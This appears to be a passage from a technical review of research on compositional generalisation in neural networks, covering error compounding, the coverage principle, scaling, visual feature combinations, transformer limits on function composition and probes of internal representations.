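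The models' written steps are better evidence that they had not learned a general procedure. When they multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. A solver that relied on its steps would rarely reach the correct answer after an error in one of them. The models had also learned partial shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication.

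Measuring how much data a model needs is another way to test whether it reuses what it knows. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained language models from scratch on four tasks, including multiplication and the number lists, together with the sub-tasks that make them up. A model that reused the sub-tasks should need few additional examples to learn the full task, but the full task always needed more examples than all its sub-tasks combined. One task, in which the model follows a trail of matching words and reports the neighbour of each, took about ten times as many examples as its sub-tasks, and the model learned it about equally well without training on the sub-tasks.

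### How small errors compound

Even rare errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves about 82% of ten-step problems (0.98¹⁰) and about 67% of twenty-step problems (0.98²⁰).

Dziri and colleagues proved a version of this for chains in which each step uses the result of the one before. They allow for the possibility that a wrong result leads back to the right one. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step and c the highest probability of such a recovery. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

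sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c

As the chain grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε), which is less than 5% when the error rate ε is 2% and the recovery rate c is 0.1%.

The proof applies to any solver with a constant error rate, whether or not it has learned the rules, and it does not show that long problems are unsolvable in practice. A model with 98% accuracy per step falls below 50% overall accuracy after 34 steps, but one with 99.9% accuracy per step does so only after 692. If a model checked its work and corrected a fifth of its mistakes at each step, the limit in the example would rise from 5% to 91%.

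Compounding of errors across steps cannot explain the sharpest failures. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on multiplications of the sizes it had trained on, so its error rate per step must have been tiny for those sizes. At the same error rate, slightly longer problems should have lowered its accuracy only slightly. Its accuracy collapsed, so each step must have become less reliable on unfamiliar sizes.

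### Fragments that behave alike

The coverage principle is a more exact account of what a learner can do with familiar pieces. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, consider a learner that can only exchange one fragment of a problem for another. It can do so safely only if training has shown the two fragments behaving alike in shared contexts. Suppose the training data contains these two-hop questions:

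| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where was Ann's husband born? | Leeds |
| Where was Dora's boss born? | Leeds |
| What does Ann's husband play? | The cello |

The new question is what Dora's boss plays. Dora's boss and Ann's husband are the same man, Carl, but the data never names him. The learner has seen the birthplace question with both "Ann's husband" and "Dora's boss", and the answer was the same. It can therefore replace "Dora's boss" with "Ann's husband" and answer "the cello".

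One shared context is weak evidence, since two different men could come from Leeds. Chang and colleagues therefore require at least k shared contexts with matching answers, and none where the answers differ. They count a problem as covered if a chain of such exchanges connects it to a training example. This definition of "coverage" is narrower than one based on the share and variety of combinations in training. A learner that relies only on exchanges has no basis for answering problems outside the covered set.

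A test of this idea replaced people and relations with meaningless symbols and random tables, which left a network little to learn except which fragments behave alike. With 50 symbols, there were about 61,000 problems whose individual steps all occurred in training. Five thousand training examples were enough to cover every test problem with one shared context, but a GPT-2-style transformer needed about 20,000 to generalise fully. With 10,000 examples, it learned problems with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few. Its accuracy on problems outside the covered set stayed at chance.

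Chang and colleagues also proved how much data this kind of learner needs. With n symbols, and apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training examples has to grow as

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Each problem has three symbols, so there are n³ possible problems. Suppose training includes each one with probability p.

1. Two fragments have n possible contexts in common. Training shows both fragments in a given context with probability p², so they share np² contexts on average.
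2. If np² is small, the chance of at least k shared contexts is roughly (np²)^k.
3. About n fragments lead to the same hidden result, as "Ann's husband" and "Dora's boss" lead to Carl. Each fragment therefore has about n(np²)^k others that it can safely replace.
4. It needs at least one. Setting this number to 1 gives p = n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

The measured data requirement grew as the number of symbols raised to the power 2.26, very close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the requirement by almost five. The exponent stayed the same when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, and Mamba, a network of a different design, also fitted the theory. Training the network to write the intermediate results made more difference, lowering the exponent on three-hop problems from 2.58 to 1.76.

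Swapping one item for another works badly when the item matters in two places. For example, the answer to "Is Ann's boss older than Ann?" depends on both who Ann's boss is and Ann's own age, so swapping Ann for Bob may change the answer even if they have the same boss. On a symbolic task with this structure, a network did not generalise fully within the normal training time, even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible problems. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network still had no single internal representation for each intermediate result. Adding written intermediate steps helped, but only partly.

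These limits apply to a learner that only exchanges fragments. Real relational tasks offer more structure, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A kinship rule, for example, works at any step of a chain, whereas each random table works at only one. The principle is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for failures on tasks with reusable rules, such as that of the network that solved both parts of a phrase with f and g but never the whole phrase.

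### New sequences and new functions

A new combination of operations may also be equivalent to one in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters. Some of these sequences have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then shifting every letter one place along the alphabet usually gives the same result as shifting first and then sorting. If one order is in training and the other in the test, a network can succeed by reusing the overall function it has already learned, without combining the operations.

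Pruthi and colleagues used random letter-substitution tables as operations, so that every sequence of operations had a different overall effect. They trained networks on 80% of the sequences and tested them on the remaining 20%. Networks trained to give only the final string scored 0% on the test, even for sequences of two operations. Adding an operation that does nothing raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, because "substitute, do nothing" in training has the same effect as "do nothing, substitute" in the test. Networks trained to write the string after every operation were nearly perfect with or without this operation.

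The zero is surprising given the coverage principle. Two different pairs of table and letter can give the same intermediate letter, and in training many such pairs seem to behave alike under several second tables. If so, the networks failed even though many of the new sequences were covered, which means that training data showing two pairs to be interchangeable does not guarantee that a network will treat them that way.

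With ordinary string operations, accuracy rose with the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training, from close to 0% when none did to about 80% when all did. Accuracy on supposedly new functions was 84% when Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of strings, but 4% when agreement on 1% was enough. The 95% threshold had left many near-equivalent sequences in both the training and test sets.

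Accuracy fell steadily as operations moved to positions where they had been rare in training, whether or not the model wrote out its steps. It also fell when the number of operations was much higher or lower than in training.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained model, Llama3-8B, which had to predict the output of short programs. Fine-tuning helped much more when the training set included other programs that computed the same functions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not control how similar the programs were in other ways.

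### When scaling up works

Larger networks had the same limits, but they did much better in another setting. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) used multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention or any built-in means of composition. Each task was to imitate a hidden "teacher" network, which the researchers made by adding together a few weight matrices, called modules, from a fixed collection. Sixteen modules give 560 possible sets of three, and each module can also have a different strength. The perceptron received an input and a description of the teacher's modules, and had to produce the teacher's output.

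The networks generalised to tasks they had not trained on when the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough capacity, it made little difference how the researchers described the modules, and even a few examples of the teacher's behaviour were enough.

Success depended on which combinations of modules appeared in training. Every module has to appear, and the combinations also have to connect the modules. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, several collections of modules can fit all the training tasks and still disagree about A combined with C, so the training tasks don't determine which is right. Rare modules also caused problems, but having a few very common ones did not.

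The study also includes a theorem about network size. For any allowed error ε, a multilayer perceptron can imitate every teacher made from M modules with a number of neurons that grows as

1/√ε + M

The number of neurons thus grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas a network that memorised every task separately would need exponentially more as the tasks combined more modules. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them, which Redhardt and colleagues describe as an open question. They suspect, and their experiments suggest, that training tends to favour simpler solutions.

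The contrast with the random tables probably arises because all the teachers combine their modules by addition, so training on one set of modules helps a network with the next. Learning one entry of a random table does not help it predict the others. The scoring also differs, since a network gets most of the credit for closely imitating a teacher but none for a wrong letter. Redhardt and colleagues mainly tested systematicity, so their results do not show that scaling up would solve problems with longer chains.

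### More images or more combinations

More training data can mean more examples of the same combinations of features or examples of new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two. They trained networks to name two features of an image, such as shape and colour, and controlled how many combinations appeared in training.

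In one experiment, each feature had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination. Quadrupling the number of images hardly helped, and accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. If every square is red and every red object is square, adding more such images cannot show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

The networks also struggled when the training data did determine the correct answer. With two combinations per value instead of one, their accuracy at recognising coloured digits still fell by about 78% on new combinations, although some other features were barely affected. More varied combinations helped much more than additional images. The table shows the general pattern. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal representations, tested whether those representations contained the features.

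| Combinations in training | Features the probe could identify | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Under 80% | Near chance |
| 25–75% | Nearly all | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Nearly all | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the network represents the features but cannot yet use them reliably in new combinations. Above 75%, its representations become roughly additive, so the vector for a red square is close to a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Such a network can work out a blue square from three other objects:

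blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to identify every new combination if the representations are perfectly additive and the feature vectors are independent. But the networks' representations became additive only after training on most of the combinations, so the theorem does not mean that two per value are enough to train a network from scratch. Large pretrained vision models such as CLIP had partly additive representations and did better than networks trained from scratch, though they still improved with more varied combinations.

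The evidence that more training data helps is stronger for text. According to *-CFQ*, more data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the combinations remained difficult at every size tested. A larger set of questions probably also contains more distinct combinations, whereas the additional images in the visual experiment repeated the same three.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) points out that an additive model, which only adds up one value per component, cannot learn even a relation as simple as whether two things are equivalent. Suppose it gives a score to the colour of each of two objects and adds the scores. The total should be 1 for red–red and blue–blue, and 0 for red–blue and blue–red. Together, the first two totals use the same four scores as the last two, so they cannot add up to 2 in one case and 0 in the other. A network needs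 later, nonlinear steps to compare the objects.

### A limit on composing functions in one pass

Some limits follow from the architecture, however good the training data is. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) considered a prompt with one list of every person's mother ("The mother of John is Helen") and another of every mother's profession ("Helen is a doctor"). The question is what John's mother does for a living.

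They proved that a single attention layer cannot always answer such questions if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where n is the number of people, H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations in the layer), d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits per number.

The proof depends on how much information can reach the position where the model gives its answer. In a single layer, the heads collect information about professions before the network has identified John's mother. They must therefore collect enough to describe the whole list of professions, since anyone on it could be his mother. That description takes n log₂ n bits, but the heads can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits.

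For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits. A list for 10,000 people needs about 132,900 bits, so the theorem implies that the layer answers at least 17% of questions wrongly, averaged over all possible lists.

The strict assumptions are that the lists are random, the network has one layer, and it has to answer immediately. A two-layer network could find Helen in the first layer and her profession in the second. A one-layer network could also find her profession if it first wrote "John's mother is Helen". This obstacle differs from the order of layers in two-hop recall because here all the facts are in the prompt.

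Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the limit to deeper networks of the kind used in language models. They proved that a network with L layers cannot compose L functions on ever longer prompts unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length. A much smaller network is enough if it has one more layer. A much smaller network with only a single layer is also enough if it writes out L steps.

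This theorem has little bearing on failures at realistic prompt lengths. It rules out only networks for which Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06, which every useful network exceeds. The functions in the theorem also take an additional input at most of their steps, and a simple chain of relations has no such input. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that it seems to be unknown whether the same limit applies to simple chains.

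### Looking for composition inside the network

A network's internal representations may predict its success more directly than its training data does. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify a task's modules from a network's internal activity. The better the probe worked, the better the network generalised. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost this information, even when the input listed the modules. The relationship also held, more weakly, in four image generators, which drew prompts like "a panda with melon as eyes" more successfully when a probe could identify the parts of the prompt.

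An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how well a network's representations preserve the structure of composition. If "twice" has a consistent effect inside the network, the same operation should turn the representation of "jump" into that of "jump twice" and the representation of "walk" into that of "walk twice". They trained a small additional model to learn this operation and called its average error the homomorphism error, after the mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure.

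An and Du trained small transformers on commands similar to SCAN's and inserted meaningless words such as "foo" into the training data. Across different amounts of noise, the homomorphism error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new commands. Noise may have caused both the higher error and the lower accuracy, so they also trained networks to keep the error low. This improved accuracy on new commands (p = 0.023), which is moderate evidence that the relationship is causal.

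It is less clear that the measure captures composition. In the training experiment, the target representation of "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the additional model receives vectors for the same two words. If those vectors also come from "jump twice", the model can reach zero error by averaging them, regardless of how the network combines the words. The benefit could then come from another effect of the additional training, such as keeping the vectors within a manageable range.

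Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, studied how much concepts' representations overlap. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If two concepts with similar directions are active together, the network may confuse them. Lu and colleagues measure similarity with the absolute cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. For each concept in a combination, they add its similarities to the others and divide by the number of concepts. The highest result is the combination's interference score.

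Suppose the similarity is 0.1 between "jump" and "twice", 0.3 between "jump" and "left", and 0.2 between "twice" and "left". "Left" has the highest sum, 0.5, so the interference score of "jump left twice" is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The calculation uses representations of the individual words and does not require running the model on the new command.

Lu and colleagues trained small models on between 4% and 80% of the SCAN commands. In every model, a high interference score predicted errors better than chance. The same approach worked with pretrained language models on two-hop questions and on facts in different languages. For example, a model was more likely to fail to recall a fact in Spanish if its representation of the fact overlapped with directions typical of Spanish text.

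The method still needs some test results, because the researchers used a tenth of the examples to choose which layer to measure. It also requires knowing which concepts make up each problem, which is easy for SCAN but harder for ordinary questions. The evidence that interference causes the errors is indirect, since difficult or rare concepts might have both overlapping representations and more errors. A more direct test would be to change only the angle between the representations of two concepts in a trained model.
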